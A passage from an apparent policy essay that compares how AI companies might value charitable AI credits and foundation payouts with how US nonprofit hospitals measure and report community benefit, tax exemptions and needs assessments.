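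Anthropic's costs are falling quickly relative to its revenue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated from press reports that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.5 billion and that running its models cost $2.7 billion, or 60 cents per dollar of revenue. In October 2026 the company filed to go public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares that expense, for the first half of 2026, with revenue of $16.286 billion, a ratio of about 55 cents per dollar. A year earlier the company spent roughly $2 for each dollar it earned. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) puts the second quarter of 2026 alone at 48 cents. These later figures combine training new models with running existing ones, so they probably overstate the cost of serving a user.

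All these ratios divide cost by the revenue customers paid, but companies usually announce credits at list price. If customers pay 80 percent of list price on average after discounts, and serving them costs 30 percent of what they pay, serving costs 24 percent of list price. At that rate, the invented credits would cost $9.6 million to serve.

An outsider therefore can't say with confidence what a particular credit costs. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it computing power. Anthropic has not published what it pays each company or what it earns through each marketplace. The evidence supports a range of perhaps 25 to 60 percent of list price, though the figure for any one model could fall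 outside it. A company that wants its gift recognised can settle the question by publishing its own ratio of cost to list price.

### Choices that change the answer

Four choices can change the result substantially, even if no one misstates a number. The table applies each choice to the invented credits after subtracting the $2 million in fees.

| What the company counts | Net cost |
|---|---|
| All the credits it announced, at list price | $98 million |
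| The credits recipients used, at list price | $38 million |
| The credits recipients used, at average serving cost | $10 million |
| The same, if it used only spare capacity and the extra cost was 5 percent of list price | $0 |
| The same as the $10 million case, plus a share of training | $28.2 million |
| All the credits it announced, at average serving cost | $28 million |

**Average or marginal cost.** Average cost spreads the whole expense of running the models over everyone who uses them. Marginal cost is only what the company spends because of the extra users. The two differ most when a company has idle computers. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity. By value, 70 percent of this is non-cancellable, so the company pays for that share whether or not it uses it. OpenAI had commitments of about $665 billion at the end of 2025, running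 to 2030. If some of that capacity is idle at night, letting a charity use it costs little more than the electricity.

Marginal cost can also be higher than average cost. When demand for ChatGPT exceeded expectations in 2025, OpenAI had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice, according to The Decoder. A free user in a month like that may cost more to serve than the average customer.

Hospitals mostly use average cost. The cost-to-charge ratio assigns a charity patient a full share of the cost of the building and the night staff, even if the bed would otherwise have been empty. But the Catholic Health Association warns hospitals not to overstate the cost of having student nurses on the wards, since the students may not slow the staff down much and may do some of their work. The association uses average cost for the hospital's main service and something nearer to marginal cost for an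 activity that fits around it.

The same division applies to AI. A company buys capacity for all the users it expects, including the free ones, so it should report a large and permanent programme at average cost. It should report a programme that runs only when computers would otherwise be idle at its extra cost. The company shouldn't switch between the two methods from year to year to get the larger number.

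The argument for adding part of the training cost to the cost of the credits is that a company can't serve a model it hasn't trained. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on training at $4.1 billion, about one and a half times its cost of running models. Adding training in that proportion would raise the cost of the hypothetical credits from $12 million to about $30 million.

The case against counting training costs is stronger for most programmes. The company trained the model to sell it and would have spent the money without the charity programme. Much of the spending in any year also goes on models that nobody can use yet. Hospital practice also supports leaving out money already spent on an asset. If a hospital gives a clinic a computer that cost $3,000 and is now valued at $1,000 in its accounts, it reports $1,000. If the accounts value the computer at nothing, the association lets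 the hospital report only the cost of moving it. American companies generally record research costs as an expense when they incur them, so a finished model often has little or no value in the accounts.

The exception is a model that a company trains specifically for the programme, such as one for a language whose speakers are too few or too poor to make a good market. The company should count the full cost of that training, minus anything it later earns from the model. If the work produces a lasting asset, the company can spread the cost over several years. For example, a hospital that spends $1 million renovating a clinic it expects to use for ten years reports $100,000 a year for as long as the clinic serves the programme.

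**Unused credits.** Schedule H includes a question about whether a hospital budgeted for free care, but its table counts only the care the hospital gave. Likewise, the amount an AI company announces is a budget, and the amount recipients use is the gift. In the example, counting the unused credits would nearly triple the cost. Computers reserved for recipients who never came would be a real expense if the company could show that they stood idle for that reason, but it is more likely that paying customers used them.

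Low use of the credits also needs explaining. They may have expired too soon, or a small charity may have had nobody who could write the software to use them.

**The size of the giver.** The percentage in the last column of the hospital table also depends on the choice of denominator. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, a figure Zitron (2026) based on audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. For a company that size, a $10 million programme would be 0.03 percent of expenses, while the hospital in the earlier example gave 2.5 percent. A company could report a much higher percentage by using the budget of one division, or of its charitable arm, as the denominator. Hospitals have to use the total expenses of the organisation that files the return.

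### How accounting and tax rules value gifts in kind

An in-kind gift can have several correct values, depending on which rules apply. On Schedule H, a hospital reports donated goods and staff time at what they cost the hospital. Under American accounting standards, the charity that receives the gift generally records donated goods at fair value, roughly what it would have had to pay for them in the market. It records donated services only if they create or improve an asset, or if they need specialist skills that it would otherwise have had to buy.

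A charity that uses $1 million of AI credits at list price might therefore record income close to $1 million, although the company spent $300,000 to provide them. If the company normally offers charities a discount, fair value should be the discounted price. Adding the two figures would count the same gift twice. Accounting standards now require charities to show gifts in kind separately from cash and explain how they valued them, so readers can see that the income wasn't money. The charity excludes donated services from revenue on its annual IRS return.

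A company gets no charitable tax deduction for donating services. If it donates products that it makes, it can usually deduct only what they cost to make. Some products given to charities that care for ill or needy people or infants qualify for an enhanced deduction, which equals the cost plus half of the mark-up, up to twice the cost. Under that rule, a product that costs $30 to make and sells for $100 would qualify for a $60 deduction, because the cost plus half of the mark-up is $65, which is over the limit.

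A company that donates software usually gives a licence to use it and keeps the copyright. The tax code restricts deductions for gifts of only part of an interest in property, and in 2003 the IRS refused a deduction for a non-exclusive patent licence for that reason. A software licence raises much the same problem. AI credits look even more like a service, since the company runs the model on its own computers and sends the recipient the output.

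The company deducts the cost of running its computers as a business expense whoever uses them, so the programme does not add to its tax bill. At the federal rate of 21 percent, a net cost of $10 million becomes $7.9 million after tax for a profitable company. A company with losses may have to wait years for the tax saving. A taxable company's gift therefore costs it somewhat less than the same spending would cost a tax-exempt hospital, and a strict comparison would adjust for that.

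Cash is much simpler because the giver and recipient record the same amount. Since 2026, a company can deduct only the part of its gifts that falls between 1 and 10 percent of its taxable income.

### When cost is the wrong measure

Supporters of large credit programmes can fairly object that cost understates what recipients gain. The nonprofits in the invented example used AI that sells for $40 million, and their work is no less useful because the company spent less than that on computing, just as a medicine that costs a few cents to make can save a life.

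Hospital accountants recognise a programme's benefits but report them separately from its cost. In an example from the Catholic Health Association, a programme immunises children from low-income families and substantially reduces health spending. The hospital reports only the programme's cost in its accounts, and describes the savings and the better health in the accompanying text.

Measuring generosity by cost also has an odd consequence in an industry whose costs are falling. If the company in the example halves the cost of running its models, its $12 million falls to $6 million and it looks half as generous, although the nonprofits get the same service. A badly run company would look more generous than a well-run one providing the same service. Anyone who follows a programme over several years should therefore look at how many people used it and what they did with it, as well as its cost.

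List price is a poor measure of what the credits are worth to recipients. Most of the invented nonprofits weren't buying AI at list price before the programme began, either because they couldn't afford it or because they thought it was worth less. A better measure is the amount of cash a recipient would accept instead of the credits. If a food bank would rather have $2,000 than $10,000 of credits, the credits are worth less than $2,000 to it. If those credits cost the company $3,000 to honour, it could have done more good by sending the food bank that money. The estimate should also leave out whatever the recipient could have got free from a rival, as with free chatbots.

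Cost is the better measure when the question is whether a giver has done what it owes, for instance in return for a tax exemption or under a promise to give away a certain sum, because that depends on how much the giver gave up. A company that pledged $1 billion and delivered credits that cost it $100 million to provide has kept a tenth of its promise, unless it said at the start that it would count them at list price.

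Value to the recipient is a better guide than cost to the giver when a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation is choosing between programmes, since its job is to do as much good as it can with its resources. It is also the better guide for things that cost almost nothing to share. A company may spend $50,000 preparing and publishing a dataset that saves researchers years of work. Reporting that as a $50,000 gift is accurate, but the lower cost would be a foolish reason to prefer a $5 million programme of credits that hardly anybody uses.

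## How much is enough

The hypothetical hospital's net $25 million in free care was 2.5 percent of its expenses. Whether that is enough depends on what the hospital owed, and federal law sets no figure. Researchers usually estimate the tax a hospital would pay without its exemption, then check whether its community benefit cost at least as much. Hospitals and their critics get opposite answers, mainly because they count different things as benefit.

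### What the exemption is worth

No public record shows the tax that an exempt hospital would have paid, so researchers estimate it one tax at a time. *Making the hospital tax exemption work for communities* (2025), by the Lown Institute, a think tank that ranks hospitals, covers more than 1,800 hospitals in 20 states. It estimates that their exemptions were together worth an average of $26 billion a year between 2020 and 2022, or 4.2 percent of their expenses.

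| Benefit | How the institute estimates it | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| Federal income tax | 21 percent of net income, after past losses and other taxes | $8.3 billion |
| Property tax | Local rates applied to the value of real estate and equipment | $5.8 billion |
| Sales tax | State and local rates applied to spending on supplies | $4.8 billion |
| State income tax | The state's rate applied to net income | $2.7 billion |
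| Donations | Donors' estimated tax rate applied to their gifts | $2.7 billion |
| Tax-exempt bonds | The gap between corporate and nonprofit interest rates, applied to the hospital's bond debt | $1.7 billion |
| Federal unemployment tax | The federal rate applied to the first $7,000 of each worker's pay | $0.1 billion |

The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that US nonprofit hospitals received $37.4 billion in tax benefits in 2021. The estimate comes from *Estimation of Tax Benefit of US Nonprofit Hospitals* (Plummer, Socal and Bai, 2024), a peer-reviewed study of 2,927 hospitals. The study attributes $11.5 billion to federal income tax, $9.1 billion to sales tax, $7.8 billion to property tax and $3.7 billion to state income tax, with donations and smaller benefits making up the rest. About half of the total went to a couple of hundred hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's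 *Nonprofit hospitals received $37.4B in federal, local tax benefits in 2021*.

Other estimates vary widely. Godwin, Levinson and Hulver (2023), in *The Estimated Value of Tax Exemption for Nonprofit Hospitals*, put the exemption at $28.1 billion for 2020. The highest estimate, $54.4 billion for 2022, comes from *Estimates of the value of federal tax exemptions and community benefits* (2025), which the accounting firm EY prepared for the American Hospital Association. EY's estimate of state and local taxes, $41.1 billion, is about twice the $20.6 billion in the peer-reviewed study for the year before. EY describes its total as an upper bound, partly because hospitals would try to reduce their taxes if they had to pay them.

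Part of the variation comes from the hospitals' own finances. A hospital with a $100 million surplus saves up to $21 million in federal income tax, while one that breaks even saves nothing. An obligation equal to the value of the exemption would therefore rise and fall with profits, even if the hospital treated the same patients in the same way every year.

In the 20 states, hospitals spent $10.6 billion a year on charity care, or about 41 cents for every dollar of tax benefit. That was roughly 1.7 percent of their expenses, below the 2.3 percent in the study that the Congressional Research Service cites. Gerard Anderson, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, puts the national figure at about 4 percent of revenue in MPR News' *Mayo Clinic lags behind other nonprofit hospitals on charity care, community spending* (2026). By any of these figures, a typical hospital that could count only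 charity care would fall short or nearly fall short, so whether it gives enough depends on which other activities count.

### How the Lown Institute judges hospitals

The Lown Institute counts spending on charity care, subsidised health services, community health improvement, gifts to other organisations, and "community building" projects such as housing. The IRS keeps community building outside its main table, but the institute includes it because housing and similar conditions affect people's health. Of the eight categories in the IRS table, the institute leaves out three that hospitals regard as important: the Medicaid shortfall (the gap between what Medicaid patients cost to treat and what the programme pays), training health professionals, and research.

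The Lown Institute has changed its method considerably. Its 2024 report compared every hospital with the same threshold, 5.9 percent of expenses, which it took from earlier research on the value of the tax exemption (Lown Institute, 2024). The average hospital spent 3.87 percent. About 80 percent of the 2,425 hospitals fell short, by a total of $25.7 billion.

In 2025 the Lown Institute replaced the threshold with an estimate of each hospital's own tax exemption, and 54 percent of hospitals in the 20 states fell short. The institute's *Hospital Fair Share Spending, 2026* (2026) covers 3,037 hospitals nationwide and uses data for fiscal year 2023. It found that 52 percent received more in tax exemptions than they gave back. Together, those hospitals received $27.5 billion and returned $12 billion.

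Changing the method can change whether a hospital passes, even if its spending stays the same. Suppose a hospital with $1 billion in expenses spends $45 million on the five categories. It falls $14 million short of a 5.9 percent threshold. But if the threshold is the value of its exemption, and the exemption is worth 4.2 percent of its expenses, it passes by $3 million.

The estimates for UPMC Presbyterian, a hospital in Pittsburgh, changed much more. The 2024 report gave it a deficit of $268 million, which implies an exemption of about $416 million. The 2025 report gave it an exemption of $46 million and a surplus of $70 million. The method may not explain the whole difference, because the reports cover different years and the institute had to divide a shared tax return among several hospitals. Still, a newspaper reader who saw only one report's figures would have been badly misled about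 how certain they were.

The headline of the 2026 report leaves out the hospitals that returned more than they received, which got $11.3 billion in exemptions and returned $25.1 billion. Overall, nonprofit hospitals received $38.8 billion and returned $37.1 billion, so they nearly broke even on the institute's narrow count. The stronger complaint is that rich hospitals with large surpluses and valuable land get the most from the exemption, while hospitals with many poor patients give the most, sometimes in the same city.

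### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association accused the 2024 report of cherry-picking by ignoring categories that the IRS recognises. It also called the 5.9 percent threshold arbitrary because the figure rested on data from before the Affordable Care Act expanded insurance. The second criticism was largely right. When the institute estimated exemptions hospital by hospital, the rate in its 20 states was well below 5.9 percent. The institute then stopped using a threshold, but the association's president repeated the complaint about an arbitrary threshold in 2025 (Pollack (2025), in *AHA Statement on Lown Institute Fair Share Report*).

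On the association's own count, hospitals give far more than they receive. EY's study puts their benefits at $148.9 billion in 2022, nearly three times its high estimate of the exemption. That total has three parts:

- $65.1 billion for charity care and for shortfalls on Medicaid and other public programmes for people with low incomes
- $43.4 billion for training, research, subsidised services, community health and gifts
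- $40.4 billion for community building, the shortfall on Medicare, and unpaid bills that hospitals attribute to patients who would have qualified for charity care

The IRS excludes the last group from its main table. Without that group, the total falls to $108.5 billion, still twice EY's estimate of the exemption. The Medicare shortfall is the weakest part of the claim, because Medicare covers nearly everyone over 65, including the rich, and treating Medicare patients is ordinary business for almost every hospital in the country.

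The two sides therefore disagree much less about the value of the hospitals' exemption than about how much the hospitals give. The hospitals' consultants even put the exemption's value higher than the other side does.

### How one verdict reverses

Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had an exemption worth $218 million a year in the 2025 report. It spent $114 million on the five categories, leaving it $104 million short. The report does not give its spending on the three omitted categories, but figures for Oregon, where the state publishes a breakdown, allow a rough illustration. In 2024 Oregon's hospitals reported about $139 of Medicaid losses, $44 of training and $15 of research for every $100 they spent on the categories that the institute counts. With the same proportions, Cedars-Sinai's account would look like this:

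| What counts | Benefit | Against a $218 million exemption |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's five categories | $114 million | $104 million short |
| The same, plus training | $164 million | $54 million short |
| The same, plus training and research | $181 million | $37 million short |
| The same, plus training, research and Medicaid losses | $339 million | $121 million over |

In this illustration, the result depends on the Medicaid shortfall. Adding it alone would bring the hospital to $272 million, a surplus of $54 million. Cedars-Sinai's actual proportions are surely different, and as a large teaching hospital it may spend relatively more on research, but it would need only $104 million across the three categories to break even.

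The institute's 2026 report gave Mayo Clinic the largest deficit of any nonprofit hospital, $366 million, and MPR News reports that Mayo spent 0.7 percent of its revenue on charity care last year. Mayo replied that the method excludes its Medicaid losses, research and training. If those cost it more than $366 million a year after grants and fees, counting them would turn its deficit into a surplus, but its charity care would still be 0.7 percent of revenue.

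### Medicaid losses and selling below cost

The Medicaid shortfall is the largest item in the IRS table, at 44 percent of reported community benefit (Bai, Zare and Hyman, 2022, *Evaluation of Unreimbursed Medicaid Costs Among Nonprofit and For-Profit US Hospitals*). The argument for counting it is that the patients are poor, the hospital spends more on them than it gets back, and the government would otherwise have to pay the difference.

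The amount a hospital gets credit for also depends on its state. If an uninsured patient in Texas gets treatment that costs $10,000 and pays nothing, the hospital reports $10,000 of charity care. If the same patient lives in a state that has expanded Medicaid and the programme pays $7,000, the hospital loses $3,000 and gets no credit for it under the institute's method. The institute's figures fit the association's complaint about this. Hospitals in Texas, which had not expanded Medicaid, spent 6.41 percent of expenses on the five categories, compared with 1.76 percent in Michigan, which had. But hospitals in Maryland and New York spent heavily despite expansion.

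The first argument against counting the shortfall is that it grows with a hospital's own spending. If two hospitals each treat 1,000 Medicaid patients and receive $8,000 for each, the one that spends $9,000 per patient reports a shortfall of $1 million. The one that spends $12,000 reports $4 million, although it has treated no more poor people and may be badly run. The institute also argues that hospitals recover much of the loss by charging private insurers more, and that for-profit hospitals, which have no exemption to justify, have similar shortfalls. The hospital association replies that hospitals can't turn patients away because of their insurance, but that legal duty covers emergencies, and hospitals otherwise generally choose whether to take part in Medicaid.

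Counting none of the shortfall seems too harsh, and counting all of it rewards high costs. It would be fairer to calculate the shortfall from an efficient hospital's costs and count only losses beyond those that nearby for-profit hospitals also accept.

The closest equivalent in AI to a hospital's losses on Medicaid is selling below cost. Suppose a company charges a million subscribers $10 a month for a service that costs it $13 to provide. It loses $36 million a year, and could call that loss a subsidy to the public. Its claim is weaker than the hospital's because the state sets Medicaid's prices, whereas the company chose its own, perhaps to take customers from rivals, and because its subscribers may not be poor.

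Some losses should count as charitable. If a third of those subscribers had shown that they couldn't afford the full price, and the company had committed to keeping the low price for them, it could reasonably report up to $12 million. A company would be closest to a hospital's position if a public body set the price, for example if a state's schools offered a fixed amount per pupil and the company accepted it knowing it would lose money.

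### Training people

Hospitals train many of the country's doctors and nurses, and the main reason to count this training is that most of the trainees go on to work elsewhere. If a hospital stopped training nurses, its competitors would also have fewer nurses to hire.

The institute objects that Medicare pays hospitals to train doctors and that hospitals do not report all of that money on their tax returns, so the net cost they list on Schedule H can be too high. Trainees also treat patients while they learn. Only about a quarter of newly trained doctors report working in underserved areas afterwards, and 35 percent go into primary care. The institute's president, Vikas Saini, told MPR News that training doctors is part of the job of running a hospital.

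The payment objection is the stronger one, and the remedy is to subtract all the payments. Figures on where doctors work show that training is poorly aimed at shortages, but a doctor in a prosperous suburb still helps patients.

An AI company that teaches the public to use AI can make the same argument as a teaching hospital if the skills are portable. A course on checking a chatbot's answers for mistakes helps a person who later uses a rival's product or none. A course on the menus of the company's own product is closer to staff training, except that the trainees are future customers. People on a free course may also do useful work for the company, as student nurses do on the wards, for instance by testing a new feature and reporting faults, and an honest account would include that work.

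### Research that the giver also uses

Medical research can help patients everywhere, so a hospital with a national reputation may do more good through its laboratories than its clinics. Saini objects that companies or the federal government often pay for the research, so a hospital that reports it is claiming credit for someone else's money. The IRS rule on restricted grants should remove much of this double counting, but it does not resolve the institute's other complaint, that hospital research rarely addresses the needs of the people nearby.

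The strength of that complaint depends on who gave up the tax. Local governments lose property tax, and a study of a rare disease does little to compensate a town that cannot repair its schools. The federal government loses income tax, but it serves the whole country, so it has less reason to care which places benefit.

AI companies fund a lot of research that they use themselves. A company might pay for a study of how to stop chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, publish it, and use the findings to improve its own chatbot. Publication lets everyone use the findings, including competitors. But the company needed the answer anyway, so most of the spending is product development.

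If a company spends $10 million on a study and another $1 million preparing the data and methods for outsiders to use, the $1 million is clearly a gift. The $10 million counts only to the extent that the company would not have spent it for its own purposes. The company could reasonably claim all $11 million if an independent panel chose the research question and the company saw the results when everyone else did.

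### Minimum spending in state law

Congress has not set a minimum for nonprofit hospitals' community benefit, but several states have. *Oregon Not-for-Profit Hospital Community Benefit Policy* (Santos, Young and colleagues, 2025) lists Oregon, Illinois, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. Utah's hospitals must make yearly "gifts to the community" worth more than the property tax they would otherwise owe. Texas requires hospitals to spend at least 4 percent of net patient revenue on charity care.

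The Texas rule may have done harm. Santos and colleagues describe an earlier study that found no increase in charity care after the rule came in. Hospitals that had been spending more than 4 percent appeared to cut back towards that minimum, which researchers have called a "race to the bottom". A generous hospital can justify cuts to its board by pointing out that it spends more than the law requires.

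Oregon tried to avoid this by giving each hospital or health system its own minimum, based on its past spending and its finances. A profitable hospital has to spend more than a struggling one. The state updates the minimums every two years, and hospitals have 30 days to contest them.

Santos and colleagues compared trends at 56 Oregon hospitals from 2011 to 2022, before and after the state changed its rules. They found neither evidence of a race to the bottom nor an overall increase in spending. The third of hospitals that had spent least reduced charity care by 0.4 percent of operating expenses, about $321,000 per hospital, and raised spending on subsidised services by about $493,000. The researchers suspect that the state set the minimums too low. The evidence is thin because the study had no comparison group and only one year of data after the minimums took effect, and the pandemic occurred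 during the study period.

Later figures don't show hospitals clustering just above the minimum. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Total nonprofit hospital community benefit spending rebounded in 2024* (2026), 79.4 percent of hospitals and health systems met their minimum in 2024, down from 97.4 percent the year before. Spending ranged from 69.9 percent to 1,057.3 percent of the minimum. A minimum places no practical constraint on a hospital that spends more than ten times that amount. Total spending rose by 12.1 percent while compliance fell, so a rising total can hide hospitals that miss their minimums.

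Hospitals oppose minimums because their finances can change suddenly. The American Hospital Association cites the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a payments company. Ge Bai, one of the researchers behind the $37.4 billion estimate, also told Fierce Healthcare that uniform policies were unlikely to work when the exemption is worth so much more to some hospitals than to others. Oregon's formula partly addresses both objections, but doing so makes it more complex and perhaps more lenient.

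The Texas experience is a reason to avoid small flat percentages for AI companies. If companies agreed to give 1 percent of revenue, a firm that already gave 3 percent could cut its giving by two-thirds and still advertise its compliance. A minimum based on each company's past giving, and rising with its profits, would avoid that, but companies that expected such a rule would have a reason to give less before it took effect.

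### The OpenAI Foundation and the 5 percent rule

A taxable AI company has distributed enough when it has given what it promised. The standard is different for the OpenAI Foundation because it must use its assets for the public, and those assets are worth far more than any hospital's tax exemption.

The natural comparison is the 5 percent payout rule for private foundations, although it doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation as long as it counts as a public charity. The rule prevents a charity from accumulating money indefinitely after its donors have taken their tax deductions.

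The Foundation's stake was worth $130 billion in October 2025, so a 5 percent rule would require $6.5 billion a year. Beaty (2026) reports in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that the Foundation pledged in March 2026 to grant $1 billion over the following year. That is about 0.8 percent of the stake, or less than a sixth of what the rule would require. The Foundation's tax return gives a later value of $167 billion, which includes its rights to further shares. At that value, the rule would require about $8.4 billion, and the pledge comes to 0.6 percent.

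The Foundation has set no time frame for the $25 billion promised at the restructuring. The money would take 25 years to spend at $1 billion a year, and just under four at $6.5 billion a year, so the commitment is hard to compare with any minimum.

Beaty reports that the nonprofit made $7.6 million in grants in 2024 and another $40.5 million, to community organisations, in December 2025. The 2024 grants were more than half of the $14 million in net assets on that year's tax return, but less than 0.01 percent of $130 billion. How generous a charity looks can therefore depend on whether its accounts include its main asset.

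The Foundation would find the hospital method easier to satisfy. Shareholders owe no income tax on gains until they sell, so the exemption saves the Foundation little before then. If it sold $1 billion of shares that had cost it almost nothing and gave away the proceeds, it would save about $210 million in federal tax and give nearly five times that amount, a large surplus on the institute's scale. But the Foundation owes the public mainly because it holds charitable assets, so a percentage of assets is the more suitable measure.

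There are two good objections to this measure. First, assets that a private foundation uses directly in its charitable work, such as a museum's building, are left out when the 5 percent is calculated. The Foundation could argue that it holds its OpenAI shares to steer the company's development of AI, which is its charitable purpose, as much as to earn money. The second, related objection comes from Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, who argues in Beaty's article that whether the product serves humanity is as important as the money.

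The first objection has some force for the shares the Foundation needs to keep control, but less for the rest, because the Foundation can appoint directors without owning as much as 26 percent of the company. Counting ChatGPT itself as the Foundation's gift raises the earlier problem that a rival with no charitable owner gives away much the same thing.

### Selling shares that have no market

Most of the Foundation's wealth is in shares that do not trade on an exchange, and a 5 percent rule would push it to sell some every year. Forced sellers usually get poor prices. If buyers insisted on a 20 percent discount, the Foundation would have to sell shares valued at about $8.1 billion to raise $6.5 billion. It would also have to agree on a valuation each year, even though the price set in one funding round can be badly out of date by the next.

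Selling also reduces the public's share of later gains. If the Foundation sold 5 percent of its shares every year for ten years, its stake would fall from 26 percent to less than 16, even if the company issued no new shares. If the share price rose 10 percent a year, $6.5 billion of shares left unsold for a decade would be worth nearly $17 billion. A charity that expects most of AI's profits to come later has a reason to wait before selling.

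Without an end date, a foundation could use that argument every year to justify giving nothing. Shares in a single company can also fall sharply, and prudent trustees rarely keep almost all of a charity's money in one company. Some needs are also immediate. The Foundation's grants are meant to help people cope with AI's effects on jobs and mental health, and a larger grant in 2037 would do little for a worker who loses a job in 2027.

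The practical obstacles are also smaller than they look. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares to investors in an arranged sale, almost exactly what a 5 percent rule would have required of the Foundation that year. The Foundation could join the next such sale, borrow against its shares, or give shares directly to other charities willing to hold them.

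A workable minimum would let the Foundation defer part of a year's payout if the only buyers demanded a steep discount, but would require it to make up the difference within a few years. Even without a law, the Foundation could set a schedule for the $25 billion. Over ten years, that would be $2.5 billion a year, or 1.9 percent of the October 2025 stake. This is well below the legal minimum for a private foundation, but two and a half times the current pledge.

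## Who decides, and whose needs are met

A payout schedule would set how much the OpenAI Foundation gives away each year, but not who gets the money. Hospitals work under two rules meant to keep insiders from making this choice. The 1969 standard favours a board drawn from the community, and since 2010 each hospital has had to study local health needs.

In the 1969 ruling, a board of prominent citizens helped to distinguish Hospital A from Hospital B, which its own doctors ran. A community board guards against self-dealing better than it represents patients, since a banker with no financial stake in a hospital may not know why people in a poor neighbourhood miss their appointments. *National Compliance With Community Input on Nonprofit Hospital Community Benefit Activities* (Burns, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the board standard "long-forgotten" and suggests that the IRS use Schedule H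 to systematically collect information on who sits on hospital boards.

### What hospitals have to ask and publish

The IRS's *Community health needs assessment for charitable hospital organizations* describes more specific rules for needs assessments. The hospital first defines its community, which may be an area, a group such as children, or people with a particular disease. It may not leave out poor, minority or underserved people in the area its patients come from, unless they fall outside its specialty. It must count all its patients, whether or not they can pay.

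The hospital must then seek the views of a public health department and of underserved, low-income and minority residents or groups that represent them. It must also consider written comments on its last assessment and plan. It ranks the significant needs, evaluates what it did about the needs it identified last time, posts the report online, and offers free paper copies.

Finally, the hospital adopts a plan in which it describes what it will do about each significant need or explains why it will do nothing. The explanation can be brief and can cite a lack of money or expertise, or the need's low priority.

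Hospitals do not always plan to address the needs they identify. Santos (2020), in *Non-profit Hospital Targeted Health Priorities and Collaboration With Local Health Departments*, cites a study of Pennsylvania hospitals in which 87 percent identified dental health as a need and none planned to address it. All of them identified access to primary care as a need, and half planned to address it. But in Santos's own study of 785 hospitals, the priorities in their 2013 plans broadly matched the needs that earlier studies had found in hospitals' assessments, with obesity first and access to care second. Few hospitals chose housing or dental health as priorities.

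Many nonprofit hospitals do their community health needs assessments badly. *US Nonprofit Hospitals' Community Health Needs Assessments and Implementation Strategies* (Lopez, Dhodapkar and Gross, 2021) examined a random sample of 500 hospitals, 495 of which had told the IRS that they had done an assessment. The researchers found 412 of the assessments online, and 174 of those did not evaluate the results of earlier work.

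Burns and colleagues checked whether the documents of 543 hospitals followed the rule on written comments. To pass, a hospital had to show how it asked for comments, mention at least one it received, and explain how it took comments into account. Only 57 hospitals, or 10.5 percent, passed. Some of the others may have considered comments without recording it, but the people who wrote to them would have no way of knowing.

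### Whether assessments changed spending

Congress hoped hospitals would spend more on preventing illness once they had studied local needs. Gary Young of Northeastern University and his colleagues tested this with Schedule H figures from about 2,000 hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Average spending on community benefit rose from 7.6 percent of operating costs in 2010 to 8.1 percent in 2014, as KFF Health News' *Despite Prod By ACA, Tax-Exempt Hospitals Slow To Expand Community Benefits* reported. Most of the increase went to patient care. Spending on wider community health was essentially unchanged, according to Public Health Post's *Are Hospitals Spending Enough on the Community?*, and stayed below 1 percent of costs.

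The Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents teaching hospitals, reported a much larger rise in their spending on community benefits, of more than 20 percent, in *Teaching Hospitals Spent 20% More on Community Benefits Post–Affordable Care Act*. In states that expanded Medicaid, however, the hospitals moved their savings on charity care into other patient care, such as subsidised services and Medicaid shortfalls.

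Young's study has no comparison group, because the federal rule took effect for all nonprofit hospitals at about the same time. Some states had already required assessments, so *State-Level Community Benefit Regulation and Nonprofit Hospitals' Provision of Community Benefits* (Singh, Young and colleagues, 2018) could compare hospitals under different laws. It uses 2009 to 2011 data on about 1,800 hospitals a year and adjusts for size, teaching status, local income and other differences.

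Hospitals in the ten states that required assessments spent 1 percentage point more of their operating expenses on community benefit, including 0.21 points more on community health, for which the average was just under 0.5 percent. For a hospital with $1 billion in expenses, that is $10 million more in total, of which $2.1 million is for community health. The researchers also studied reporting rules, minimum spending requirements and income limits for charity care, but only assessments were associated with higher spending in every category they examined. Hospitals in states with minimum spending laws spent about 1 point less overall.

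These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because states that pass such laws may already have had more generous hospitals, and no uniform national data exist from before the laws. *Nonprofit Hospital Community Benefit in the U.S.*, a review of research from 2010 to 2019, found mixed results on the influence of state laws. The evidence suggests that a needs assessment can help, but that the national requirement to conduct one did little in its first years to move money towards prevention.

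More usefully, Massachusetts asks hospitals how much they spent on the needs they had identified. Hospitals there reported $990 million a year to the IRS but $855 million to the state, according to the Lown Institute's *Making the hospital tax exemption work for Massachusetts* (2024). The institute concludes that many hospitals count spending unrelated to their own assessments, although a few reported more to the state than to the IRS. An AI company could similarly publish one figure for everything it gave and another for what recipients had asked for.

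Even a perfect assessment covers only the community the hospital has defined. In *Structural Discrimination in Nonprofit Hospital Community Benefit Spending*, Hedquist, Blumenthal and colleagues (2025) estimated where the benefits of 2,465 hospitals went by dividing each hospital's spending among the places its inpatients came from. The fifth of counties that received the most got an average of $540 a person, compared with $22 for the fifth that received the least. Poorer counties generally received less, though the link with poverty was no longer significant when the researchers gave populous counties more weight.

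The estimate follows patients, so it would miss a programme that a hospital ran elsewhere. Still, it suggests that the benefits go mostly to places that nonprofit hospitals already serve, and no hospital is responsible for the rest. An AI company that gives through its existing users would reproduce this pattern on a larger scale, because people without an internet connection, or in countries where the product isn't available, would get nothing.

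### California's health insurers

In the 1990s, some of California's nonprofit health insurers wanted to become for-profit companies. They had built up their assets as charities, so the state let them convert only if those assets stayed in charitable use. Health Net's conversion created the California Wellness Foundation in 1992, and Blue Cross of California's created the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment in 1996.

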